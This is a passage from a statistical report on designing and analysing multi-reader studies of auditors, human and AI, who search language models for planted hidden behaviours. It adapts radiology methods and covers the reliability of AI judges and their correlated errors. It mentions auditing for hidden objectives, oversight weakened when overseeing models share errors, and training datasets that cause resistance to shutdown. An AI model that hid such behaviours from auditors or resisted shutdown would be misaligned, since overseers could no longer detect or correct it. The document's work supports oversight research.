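In 1995 Obuchowski and Rockette proposed a method for radiology that allows for both readers and cases. In terms of audits, it describes the accuracy of auditor *j* under tool condition *i* as a sum:

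accuracyᵢⱼ = *μ* + *τ*ᵢ + *R*ⱼ + (*τR*)ᵢⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

- *μ* is the overall mean.
- *τ*ᵢ is the tool effect. The difference between its values for the two conditions is the average gain that the study wants to estimate.
- *R*ⱼ is the auditor effect, or how much better or worse auditor *j* is in general.
- (*τR*)ᵢⱼ is the tool-by-auditor interaction, which lets some auditors benefit more from the tool than others.
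- *ε*ᵢⱼ is the error, or how far the measured accuracy is from what this auditor would average over many sets of models. It comes from the choice of models and from within-auditor variation.

An ordinary analysis of variance would assume that the errors are independent. Here they are not, because everyone reads the same models. The method therefore allows three covariances, which are positive when two errors tend to go in the same direction:

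| Errors of | Under | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| The same auditor | Different tool conditions | Cov1 |
| Different auditors | The same tool condition | Cov2 |
| Different auditors | Different tool conditions | Cov3 |

If the study happens to include many easy models, every auditor does better under both conditions. This raises all three covariances but does not change the gain. *Chapter 16 DBM method background*, from an online textbook on reader studies, gives an analogy from the physicist Robert Wagner. Someone on shore measures the heights of the masts of two neighbouring boats in a rough sea. Each height varies a lot, but the difference between them stays fairly constant because the same waves lift both boats.

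Some of the noise doesn't cancel. If the study includes unusually many models whose behaviour the tool exposes, every auditor does better than usual with the tool but not with chat alone. Cov2 is then larger than Cov3, and the difference measures how much the auditors' gains vary together because of the models.

#### The variance of the gain

Let *n* be the number of auditors, *V*ₜₐ the variance of the tool-by-auditor interaction and *V*ₑ the variance of the error. In a fully crossed study, the variance of the average gain is

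(2/*n*) × [*V*ₜₐ + *V*ₑ − Cov1 + (*n* − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)].

The study compares each auditor with themselves, so the auditor effect, meaning that some auditors are better than others, cancels out. The only difference between auditors that still matters here is how much each one gains.

Researchers can estimate this variance more simply from the gains. Write *s*² for the variance of the gains across auditors and *K* for the estimate of Cov2 − Cov3. The estimated variance of the average gain is then

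*s*²/*n* + 2*K*.

More auditors reduce the first part but not the second, which comes from the models that all of them share.

When the outcome is a success rate, *K* is easy to calculate. For two auditors using the same tool, the researchers take the covariance of their success rates across the 56 models and divide it by 56. Averaging the results over all pairs of auditors and both tool conditions gives an estimate of Cov2. The same calculation with one auditor's chat results and another's tool results gives Cov3. AuditBench has only 14 behaviours, so a study like it should leave out whole behaviours when it estimates the covariances, just as the bootstrap should draw whole behaviours, and for the same reason.

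#### The F test

The test of whether the tool makes any difference compares the square of the average gain, *d*, with its estimated variance:

*F* = *d*² / (*s*²/*n* + 2*K*)

Software usually reports this test in terms of mean squares. For two tool conditions, the mean square for tools, MS(T), is *nd*²/2, and the mean square for the tool-by-auditor interaction, MS(TR), is *s*²/2. The test statistic is then *F* = MS(T) / [MS(TR) + *nK*].

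The *F* distribution has two numbers of degrees of freedom, which determine how large *F* must be to count as evidence. The first is 1 when there are two tool conditions. For the second, Obuchowski and Rockette used *n* − 1, but this made the test far too cautious. *Chapter 20 Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis*, from the same textbook, recounts a simulation with 2,000 studies in which the two imaging methods were equally good. A valid test at the 5% level should have found a false difference in about 100 of them, and this one found none. The statistician Stephen Hillis replaced *n* − 1 with

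(*n* − 1) × (1 + 2*nK*/*s*²)²,

and the simulated error rate rose to the intended 5%. *A comparison of denominator degrees of freedom methods* (2007) examines how this choice affects the conclusions. The new number is larger because the study estimates *K* from many cases, so that part of the variance is much better known than the part that depends on a few readers.

In the example, *d* is 6 and *s*² is 86. If *K* is 4 squared percentage points, the variance of the average gain is 86/5 + 8 = 25.2, and *F* is 36/25.2 = 1.43. The denominator degrees of freedom are 4 × (1 + 40/86)² = 8.6. An *F* at least this large would occur about 26% of the time if the tool made no difference on average.

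The standard error rises from 4.1 to 5.0 points, but the 95% interval is almost the same as before, at −5.4 to 17.4. The extra degrees of freedom reduce the multiplier from 2.78 to 2.28, which happens to cancel the increase. If *K* were 16 instead of 4, the interval would widen to between −8 and 20.

The tool may still be useful. The interval includes a gain of 15 points, which would be valuable, but five auditors were too few to distinguish such a gain from no gain at all.

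Sometimes a developer wants to know how often auditors with the tool find a hidden behaviour, rather than how much the tool adds. With only one condition, the variance of the average success rate is *s*²/*n* + Cov2, where *s*² is now the variance of the auditors' success rates. The five rates with the tool have a variance of 40. If Cov2 is 20, the standard error is √(8 + 20) = 5.3, and the interval around 48% runs from about 37% to 59%. Most of this uncertainty comes from differences between the models, because there is no second condition to cancel their effect.

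### Two other methods

Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz published an earlier solution in 1992, and several hundred studies have used it. It replaces each reader's single accuracy figure with one value per case, using a technique known as the jackknife. For an audit with *c* models, the steps are:

1. Calculate an auditor's accuracy on all *c* models.
2. Leave out one model and calculate it again.
3. Multiply the first figure by *c*, multiply the second by *c* − 1, and subtract. The result is the pseudovalue for the model left out.
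4. Repeat for every model, auditor and tool condition, and run an ordinary analysis of variance on the pseudovalues.

With five readers, two imaging methods and 200 cases, this gives 2,000 numbers to analyse instead of 10. If accuracy is a plain success rate, the pseudovalue is the auditor's success rate on that model. For the area under the ROC curve it is an artificial quantity, and critics object that the method treats pseudovalues as if they were independent observations. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* explains why this matters less than it might seem: the current versions of this method and Obuchowski and Rockette's give the same results when both use the jackknife and the same accuracy measure. A new study can use the Obuchowski-Rockette method, which also works with other ways of estimating the covariances. The pseudovalue method is mainly worth knowing for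 reading older papers.

Brandon Gallas's method is more useful when a study is not fully crossed, because it calculates the variance directly from the individual reads and doesn't require every auditor to have done every read. The *iMRMC* software (Gallas, 2023) handles any pattern of reads, including missing ones, and also analyses yes-or-no verdicts. The software would suit the 240-read study described earlier, in which no auditor reads the same model both with and without the tools. The method also makes it easier to plan a study whose proportion of affected models differs from the pilot's.

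However, the method works with fewer measures of accuracy. Hillis (2023), in *Relationship between Obuchowski-Rockette-Hillis and Gallas methods*, explains that the measure's variance must have an unbiased estimate. The area calculated directly from the scores meets this requirement, but the area under a fitted curve generally does not.

Both methods can produce a negative variance, which is impossible, when the two tool conditions are nearly identical. The true value of Cov2 − Cov3 is then about zero, so the estimate will be negative about half the time, and a sufficiently negative estimate makes the whole variance negative. Hillis (2023), in *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, simulated studies of two identical tests with 25 diseased and 25 healthy cases. Without a safeguard, the variance was negative in about 10% of studies with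 three readers, 5% with five and 1% with ten.

The usual Obuchowski-Rockette method avoids this by setting *K* to zero whenever its estimate is negative. In the same simulations, its average false positive rate stayed between 4% and 6.5%. Audits could easily produce such data, since an auditor who ignores a tool, as the AuditBench auditor often did, is in effect using chat alone.

### Random or fixed auditors

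An analysis can treat auditors as random, meaning a sample from a wider population, or as fixed, meaning the only auditors the result is about. It can treat models in the same way. With fixed auditors, the interaction drops out of the variance, which becomes

(2/*n*) × [*V*ₑ − Cov1 + (*n* − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)].

If *V*ₑ − Cov1 is 14 in the example, this is 0.4 × (14 + 16) = 12. The same data then support four different claims:

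| Auditors | Models | The claim is about | Standard error | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | These auditors on these models | 1.05 | 4 to 8 |
| Fixed | Random | These auditors on similar models | 3.5 | −0.8 to 12.8 |
| Random | Fixed | Similar auditors on these models | 4.1 | −5.5 to 17.5 |
| Random | Random | Similar auditors on similar models | 5.0 | −5.4 to 17.4 |

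Treating auditors as fixed makes sense when a developer will use exactly these auditors in future, because the results don't need to generalize to others. The analysis can also estimate how the tool affects each auditor. The variance of one auditor's gain is 2 × (*V*ₑ − Cov1) = 28, so its standard error is 5.3 points. Auditor A's gain of 18 has an interval from about 8 to 28, which is good evidence that the tool helps A. Auditor C's loss of 6 could be chance.

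Treating the models as fixed is less often appropriate, but it can help answer a secondary question, such as whether experienced auditors do better than novices. In radiology, researchers sometimes compare specialists with trainees on the study's own cases to gain statistical power, and accept that the answer might differ on other cases.

Researchers should choose between these analyses before they see the results, because the choice can change the conclusion. In the example, treating the auditors as fixed raises the lower end of the interval from −5.4 to −0.8. With slightly different data, it would have risen above zero, and a researcher could be tempted to switch to the fixed-auditor analysis.

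#### Two or three auditors

*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* recommends at least four readers, and preferably more, for a claim about readers in general. With fewer, it advises treating the readers as fixed, so the conclusions apply only to them. A study with three auditors, for example, can still show that a tool improved their accuracy, which is a useful first result when nobody has tested the tool before.

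The reason for the minimum is that two or three gains say very little about how much gains vary. Suppose that auditors' true gains have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the study includes so many models that no other noise remains. The 95% interval would typically extend this far on each side of the average:

| Auditors | Standard error | Multiplier | Distance to each end |
|---|---|---|---|
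| 2 | 7.1 | 12.7 | 90 points |
| 3 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 25 points |
| 4 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 16 points |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 12 points |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 7 points |
| 20 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5 points |

With two auditors, the interval would include almost any possible gain. With four, the standard error is 10/√4 = 5 points no matter how many models they read, so even a study with a thousand models could easily miss a gain of 10 points.

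Two or three auditors can produce a narrow interval just because their gains happen to be similar. If three auditors gained 5, 6 and 7 points, the interval would run from 3.5 to 8.5, before allowing for differences between models. That interval is convincing only if the three are a reasonable sample of the auditors the claim is about, and nobody can judge that from three similar gains.

### How many auditors and models

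Researchers can plan a study from the variances in a pilot. If the pilot had *c*₀ models and the new study will have *c*, the predicted variance of the average gain is

(2/*n*) × {*V*ₜₐ + (*c*₀/*c*) × [*V*ₑ − Cov1 + (*n* − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]}.

Adding models shrinks everything in the square brackets but does not change *V*ₜₐ, which is half the variance of the auditors' true gains. An auditor's true gain is their average gain over many sets of models. To estimate *V*ₜₐ, the researchers subtract *V*ₑ − Cov1 from *s*²/2 and add *K*, which gives 43 − 14 + 4 = 33 in the example. The true gains then have a standard deviation of √66 = 8.1 points. With an average gain of 6 points, about 95% of auditors would have a true gain between −10 and 22 points, and nearly a quarter would do worse with the tool.

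If the five-auditor study served as a pilot, the standard errors for larger studies would be:

| Auditors | 56 models | 112 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0 |

Doubling the auditors helps more here than doubling the models, though both double the number of runs and neither is enough alone. With 56 models, the standard error cannot fall below 2.8 points however many auditors take part, because every auditor's gain depends on the same models. A study with ten auditors and 112 models would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true average gain of 10 points, compared with about 40% for the original study.

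More runs per model would hardly help. In the pooled analysis, the randomness of the runs contributed a standard error of 1.05 points, which accounts for only 1.1 of the total variance of 25.2. Unlimited runs would reduce the total standard error from 5.0 to 4.9. Having 20 auditors do four runs per model would reduce it to about 3.6 with the same 4,480 runs per condition.

#### An example from radiology

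*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* illustrates the planning with data from a real pilot study. Five radiologists looked for tears in the wall of the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan of 114 patients. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.941 for one kind and 0.897 for the other. The interval for the difference ran from just below zero to 0.088, so the difference could have been negligible or important.

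The software calculates that a new study would need six radiologists and 170 patients, or five radiologists and 213 patients, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05. Three radiologists would not be enough even with 2,000 patients. With three radiologists and unlimited patients, the true difference would be over four standard errors. But three radiologists leave only two degrees of freedom, so the observed difference would have to exceed 4.3 standard errors to be statistically significant, and the chance of that is about 60%.

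If the five radiologists were fixed, 126 patients would be enough instead of 213. The saving comes entirely from making a narrower claim.

#### Where the inputs come from

Researchers should make the new study large enough to detect the smallest difference that would matter in practice. For example, a developer might decide that a tool has to raise the detection rate by 10 percentage points to justify its cost. If researchers base the study's size on the gain from the pilot instead, it may be too small to detect a lesser gain that would still be worthwhile.

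A pilot with few auditors also gives a poor estimate of how much auditors vary. The standard deviation of 9.3 points in the example has a 95% interval from about 5.6 to 27, so it is sensible to repeat the calculation with a larger value and see whether the planned study would still be useful.

Without a pilot, researchers can start from a guess about the range of true gains. If they expect 95% of auditors to gain between 0 and 20 points, the standard deviation is 20/3.92 = 5.1 points and *V*ₜₐ is 13. They can take the other variances from similar studies, but published values need checking. In one collection of 20 radiology studies, 14 of the reported values of *V*ₜₐ for the area under the ROC curve exceeded 0.125, which is impossible if every reader's true area is between 0.5 and 1. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* suggests that the radiology researchers forgot to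 divide by the number of cases, 529, because dividing gives plausible values.

### When the area under the curve is a poor outcome

All these calculations require one accuracy figure for each auditor under each tool condition. In radiology this is usually the area under the ROC curve, but that measure works less well when auditors use only a few confidence levels.

An auditor might give every model a probability of either 5% or 95%, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. The area under the ROC curve calculated directly from these scores is the average of the sensitivity and specificity, 0.75. Software that fits a smooth curve instead treats the scores as coming from two overlapping bell curves, one for affected models and one for clean ones. If the bell curves have equal spread, the area is 0.86. This gap of 0.11 is larger than the effect of many tools. Mallett and colleagues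 put the typical difference between two tests in published clinical studies at about 0.07.

A tool could also raise the area without changing any verdicts. If the same auditor flagged the same models but used graded probabilities, the directly calculated area could be as high as 0.96. This would help a developer who used the scores to decide which models to investigate first, but not one who acted only on the flags.

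The problem is common in tasks where the reader decides whether something is present. Mallett and colleagues cite a review of several such studies in which, with few exceptions, more than 90% of the confidence scores were above 89% or below 11%. In their own study of bowel scans, so many scores were missing that only 15% to 47% of the patients helped determine the shape of each reader's curve. They add that better tests make the problem worse, because readers become more certain and their scores move to the ends of the scale.

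Training readers to spread their scores would make the curve easier to fit, but Mallett and colleagues share the concern that readers trained this way might not behave as they do in practice. An auditor who is nearly certain about most models shouldn't have to invent finer distinctions for the sake of the analysis.

A study can collect yes-or-no verdicts as well as graded scores, so that it doesn't have to rely on the area under the ROC curve. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, readers gave both a graded score and a decision on whether to recall the patient. AI help raised the area modestly, but diagnostic accuracy didn't change significantly. The researchers analyzed the area with the Obuchowski-Rockette method and the yes-or-no decisions with regression models that can include random effects for both readers and cases.

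The Obuchowski-Rockette method can also analyse sensitivity and specificity directly. A tool that makes auditors more suspicious may raise sensitivity and lower specificity, so the developer must decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each additional hidden behaviour found. Mallett and colleagues cite a survey in which women were willing to accept 500 false alarms in breast screening for one more cancer detected. The area under the curve implicitly weights the two kinds of error, and its weighting may not match the developer's. If the developer chooses a weighting in advance, the researchers can combine sensitivity and specificity into a single score for each auditor and analyse gains in that score in the same way.

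## When the auditors are AI systems

Researchers who want a second radiologist can ask another person to read the scans. It is less obvious what counts as a second AI auditor. Any change to the model, prompt, tools or budget technically creates a new auditor, but two auditors with the same model and prompts that differ by one sentence have much more in common than two people do.

### What each kind of repetition measures

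| What changes between reads | What the differences in results show |
|---|---|
| Nothing (another run) | Within-auditor variation |
| Wording of the prompt | Sensitivity to phrasing that shouldn't matter |
| Background information in the prompt | Effect of what the auditor knows at the start |
| Scaffold, the program that passes tool outputs to the model and manages its memory | Effect of how the investigation is organized |
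| Underlying model | The closest counterpart to differences between people |

Repeated runs of an AI auditor give different results mainly because language models generate text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at zero the model always outputs the most likely next word. Even then, runs can differ. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) cites research in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between identical runs with the settings at their most deterministic.

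Suppose a study uses *m* underlying models with *p* prompts each and *r* runs per prompt, always on the same targets. The variance of the average success rate is then

*V*ₘₒdₑₗ/*m* + *V*ₚᵣₒₘₚₜ/(*mp*) + *V*ᵣᵤₙ/(*mpr*).

If success rates have a standard deviation of 8 points between underlying models, 5 between prompts and 6.6 between runs, four ways of spending the same 60 runs give very different precision:

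| Underlying models | Prompts per model | Runs per prompt | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 2.7 |

Researchers who used all 60 runs on one auditor would calculate a standard error of only 0.9 points, because their data would not capture the other two sources of variation. That figure is valid only if they treat the auditor as fixed. A claim about AI auditors in general requires data from auditors built on several underlying models.

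### The case for AI auditors

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic argued for using AI auditors in 2025. People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, they differ in skill, and it is nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for meaningful statistics. Researchers can instead start many AI agents from an identical state and run them in parallel. They can then test whether a tool is useful by comparing the agents' average success with and without it, as Sheshadri and colleagues later did with AuditBench.

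Bricken and colleagues tested their investigator agent on the hidden-objective game that three of four human teams had solved. Under realistic conditions, 13% of single runs succeeded, partly because the agent tended to stick with an early hypothesis. Pooling findings from many runs helped considerably. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so even these results may overstate its ability.

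They caution that agents are imperfect proxies for people. Some of the agents' failures resembled human ones, but others did not, such as forgetting earlier findings during a long investigation. The agents' results are therefore a less reliable guide to which tools would help a human auditor. For example, a tool that returns thousands of lines of output might confuse an agent with a poor memory but be useful to a person who takes notes.

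### Automated explanations of features

Researchers often automate the explanation of sparse-autoencoder features completely. One language model, the explainer, reads texts that strongly activate the feature and describes what they have in common. Another, the scorer, tests the description on a set of texts. In July 2026, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much the resulting scores depend on arbitrary choices. They used four kinds of score:

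- **Simulation:** the scorer predicts how strongly the feature will activate, and the score is the correlation with the actual activations.
- **Detection:** the scorer has to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that don't.
- **Fuzzing:** the scorer judges whether the marked words in a text are the ones that fit the description.
- **Purity:** the scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept, and the score is high if the feature activates most strongly on texts that do.

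The features came from two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and the researchers aimed for about 250 features per experiment. They varied one thing at a time. They used four collections of text (two of general web text, one of Wikipedia and one of code), five random draws of ten texts from the 100 that most activated each feature, two explainers (Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini), and four wordings of each explanation.

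The table gives intraclass correlations, first for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B. A value near 0 means that a feature's score under one condition barely predicts its score under another.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
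| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Some dependence on the text collection is legitimate, since a feature can have a clear meaning in web pages and none in computer code. But scores also disagreed between the two collections of general web text, where this explanation is weak. Scores should not depend on which texts are randomly drawn, yet simulation and purity scores showed no consistency across random draws.

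The researchers conclude that the noise came mainly from the texts used for scoring, not the explanations. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly identical explanations, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. An audit can have the same problem if its method of grading verdicts is less stable than the verdicts.

#### Where the variation came from

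The researchers also estimated how much each choice contributed to the total variation. The ranges below cover the four kinds of score:

| Source | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 24–60% | 23–46% |
| Draw of texts | 11–63% | 8–62% |
| Explainer | 5–11% | 5–9% |
| Wording | 4–29% | 5–57% |
| Autoencoder design | 0–2% | 0–15% |

Researchers often use these scores to compare autoencoder designs, but the design mattered much less than the other choices combined. The highest figures for wording come from fuzzing, which van der Ben and colleagues consider unreliable under every condition. The shares exclude differences between features and add up to about 100%, so they only rank these five sources against one another. They are also approximate, because the researchers did not test every combination of choices.

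The small share for the explainer is weak evidence that the choice of interpreter matters little. The study used only two explainers, both small commercial models of similar ability, and gave them the same instructions and texts. Neither had to decide what to examine, and auditors of whole models often differ in that decision.

#### Stable averages and unstable rankings

The average detection score for Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 in all five draws, but the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another only about as much as random selections would. With some 240 features, that is fewer than one shared feature on average. An auditor using these scores to choose ten features to investigate would therefore get an almost entirely new list each time, and the averages alone would not reveal the problem. For simulation, even the averages were unstable, ranging from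 −0.12 to 0.52.

Gemini Flash did all the scoring, so the results can't show how much scores would change with a different scorer. It also wrote the alternative wordings, which the researchers acknowledge could make scores look less sensitive to wording than they are. They recommend repeating an evaluation with several draws before interpreting it, since this check takes the fewest resources and often exposes the most instability.

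### The same verdict for different reasons

An AI auditor can also give very consistent verdicts but inconsistent reasons for them. Shergadwala had four language models judge 320 AI-written texts for human resources departments, such as performance reviews. The judges answered yes-or-no questions about whether each text followed its instructions, and gave a justification. Each judge assessed every text 90 times at a temperature of zero.

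Repeated verdicts by the same judge agreed more than 99% of the time. To measure the consistency of the reasons, Shergadwala grouped similar justifications and calculated what share of the runs fell into the largest group:

| Question | Share of runs giving the most common reason |
|---|---|
| Is the review at most 200 words long? | 19% |
| Is the vision statement action-oriented? | 35% |
| Does the review have a constructive tone? | 71% |
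| Does the review give at least two project examples? | 96% |

An AI judge checking whether a text is within a word limit might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another, and conclude both times that the text is short enough. At most one of those counts can be right, so the judge's counting is unreliable even though its verdicts agree. The same kind of error could change the verdict on a text close to the limit.

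The 35% figure is less worrying. Judges who called a statement action-oriented cited "transform" in one run and "lead" in another, and both can be good evidence. The grouping method was also strict because it had to distinguish 155 words from 156, so it probably separated some reasons that meant nearly the same thing.

These judges assessed finished texts and never saw a model's internals, but the same thing could easily happen in an interpretability audit. An auditor might report in ten runs that a model is sycophantic, citing different features each time and misreading most of them. Shergadwala recommends using code to check anything that code can verify. In an audit, that would include counts, such as how many of 50 replies contained flattery, once someone has labelled them.

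### Agreement between different models

In *CUAAudit*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) compared five models as auditors of AI agents that operate a computer. Each auditor saw the agent's instructions and a screenshot of the final screen, and judged whether the agent had completed the task. Kappa between pairs of auditors ranged from 0.54 to 0.76, and was highest for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Mac tasks. The same pair's kappa was 0.66 on Windows tasks, which were harder for all five auditors.

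Agreement was far lower in a medical study, *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025). Three small open models judged whether each chatbot response advised the patient to manage symptoms at home, whether it advised seeing a doctor, and whether it advised getting tests or seeing a specialist. The average kappa was 0.12. On the question about tests and specialists, one pair of models agreed on 97.6% of responses but had a kappa of zero, because both answered no nearly every time and rarely answered yes for the same response. On the other two questions, one model answered yes almost every time, while the other two were stricter.

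The choice of evaluator could even reverse a finding. The researchers compared a chatbot's answers to patients who wrote with and without attention to detail. By one evaluator's judgments, the chatbot advised patients who left out details to see a doctor more often than the other patients, and by another's, less often. Both differences were statistically significant, although the evaluators had judged the same answers. More answers would have narrowed both confidence intervals but would not have shown which evaluator was right.

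The evaluators in the two studies judged screens and written answers without interpretability tools, so the figures can't be applied to audits in which the auditor has to interpret activations. The figures do show that changing the underlying model can make a large difference even when every evaluator has the same material and question.

### Shared errors

High agreement between models can also be misleading, because the models may be making the same mistakes. On the Windows tasks in Sumyk and Kosovan's results, GPT-4o was wrong 29% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 25%. Their kappa of 0.66 means they gave different verdicts on at most about 17% of tasks. Since their error rates add up to 54%, both must have been wrong on at least 18% of tasks. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 7%.

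Some of the overlap in AI auditors' mistakes probably comes from the evidence. A final screenshot may not show whether an agent saved a file, which could mislead any auditor, human or AI. But language models have another reason to make the same mistakes, since developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods.

#### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using two large collections of multiple-choice results. In the first, which covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions with three wrong options each, the models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second, which covered 349 models and usually had nine wrong options per question, they did so 42%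 of the time, compared with 13% at random.

Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others for anyone. But the overlap also depended on how the models were related. In the larger collection, it was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same basic architecture. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

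Using models from different companies is a sensible precaution but doesn't guarantee independence. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a study that used both would in effect have had one auditor. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

#### Measuring similarity between errors

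Kappa can't show whether errors are shared, because two good auditors will agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that allows for accuracy. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, and it has the same form as kappa:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

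The difference is in the expected agreement. Kappa bases it on how often each auditor gives each verdict, and CAPA bases it on how often each is right. For yes-or-no verdicts by auditors with accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂, it is

*a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂).

When there are more than two possible answers, the second term is divided by the number of wrong answers, because two auditors who are both wrong may choose different ones. If the auditors give probabilities, the observed agreement is the chance that an answer drawn from one auditor's probabilities matches an answer drawn from the other's.

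The two auditors from the beginning of this report agreed on 18 of 20 models but missed the same six planted behaviours. Their accuracies were 70% and 60%, so with independent errors they would have agreed on 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of the models. They agreed on 90%. This gives a CAPA of 0.36/0.46 = 0.78, which means their errors were very similar.

CAPA measures whether two auditors' mistakes are related, rather than their verdicts, as kappa does. If both auditors have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 and their errors are independent, their CAPA is zero on any mix of models, while their kappa is above zero and changes with the mix. Because CAPA requires each auditor's accuracy, researchers can calculate it only where they know the correct verdicts, as with planted-behaviour models and clean ones.

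Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They saw only a slight increase in similarity on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. All of this evidence comes from tests with fixed answers and from models that are now old. Nobody has measured how often AI auditors make the same errors when they interpret activations, and newer models' errors could be more or less similar than those of the models tested.

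#### Judges that favour similar models

Shared errors also distort grading. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own. The average correlation between score and similarity was 0.84, partly because better models score higher and resemble the judges more. The correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy.

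For example, a large Qwen model wrongly ranked a small Qwen model above a large Llama model. It judged 71% of the small Qwen model's answers to be correct and 67% of the Llama model's, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

A language model judge that shares an auditor's misconception will find the auditor's explanation persuasive. This risk is greatest when the truth is unknown and the judge decides which of two auditors has the better explanation. Telling the judge what the planted behaviour is removes much of the problem, because the judge can then compare an auditor's description with the true one instead of relying on its own opinion. An AI auditor might also be too lenient with a target built on a similar model, although Goel and colleagues did not test that.

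The same issue affects a multi-reader study that treats its auditors as a random sample. Four versions of one company's model and one version of another's are closer to a sample of two than of five. Researchers can report results separately for each developer or limit their claim to the auditors they tested.

### Standing in for a person

Whether an AI auditor can replace a human one depends on the human's role. If the role is to give the verdicts that people would give, the AI should be tested on how well it agrees with people. The agreement need not be perfect, since people disagree with one another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for deciding when a language model can replace human annotators, who label data for research. The test needs only a modest number of examples that people have annotated. In the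 paper's experiments, only some models could replace people, and the result also depended on the prompt.

An audit study can make a comparison of this kind by leaving out one person at a time. Suppose three people and an AI auditor each give yes-or-no verdicts on the same 40 models:

| Person left out | That person's agreement with the other two | AI's agreement with the same two | Difference (95% interval) |
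|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0 points (−10 to 10) |
| B | 77.5% | 77.5% | 0 points (−10 to 10) |
| C | 72.5% | 82.5% | 10 points (−4 to 24) |

The AI agrees with the remaining people at least as well as the person it would replace does. But the intervals are wide enough that it could be up to 10 points worse than A or B. The researchers should decide before the study how much worse would be acceptable. If the limit is 5 points, 40 models are too few to show that the AI can replace A or B.

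#### When people are a poor standard

Agreement with people is the wrong test of an AI auditor if people are often mistaken. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to predict which of eight unwanted behaviours a model would pick up from a set of training data (*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, 2026). The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time on 64 datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time on the same datasets.

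With those accuracies, the model and the people could both be right or both be wrong in at most 77% of cases. A test based on agreement would therefore penalize the model for being more accurate. However, its lead may come partly from one answer that was often correct. When it missed the behaviour that a dataset was designed to cause, it usually answered that the dataset would cause resistance to being shut down, which was true of 67% of the datasets. When only the designed behaviour counted as correct, the model scored 57% and the people 21%, with 12.5% expected from guessing.

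This test involved reading training data, without access to a model's internals. Researchers can make the same comparison in an interpretability audit by using models with planted behaviours and clean models, and assessing sensitivity and specificity separately.

#### When the AI is there to test tools

An AI auditor that is as accurate as people on average may still be a bad proxy for them in a study of tools. Suppose that people and the AI both succeed 40% of the time with chat alone. With a feature list, the AI's success rate rises to 55%, while people's stays at 40%. Researchers who tested only the AI would recommend the list to human auditors, even though it wouldn't help them.

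To check for this, researchers need to compare the gain from the tool in both groups. The AI can test every tool on every model, and people can then test the most promising one on a smaller set of models they haven't seen. If the gains differ by more than chance would explain, the AI's ranking of tools applies only to AI auditors. People's reads are scarce, so it makes sense to use them on the tools the developer is most likely to give to human auditors.

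The result of any of these tests applies only to the auditor that was tested, so at least part of the test needs to be repeated when the underlying model, prompt or scaffold changes. An AI that passes also can't necessarily replace a whole group of people. In the example with 40 models, it could perhaps replace person C, and the study would still have two people whose mistakes differ from the AI's. If copies of the AI replaced all three people, they would agree with one another more often than the people did, but they would all miss any behaviour that one copy was bound to miss.

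## Combining verdicts when auditors disagree

A developer who collects several auditors' verdicts on a model has to make one decision about it. The same verdicts can lead to very different results, depending on the rule for combining them.

### The arithmetic of each rule

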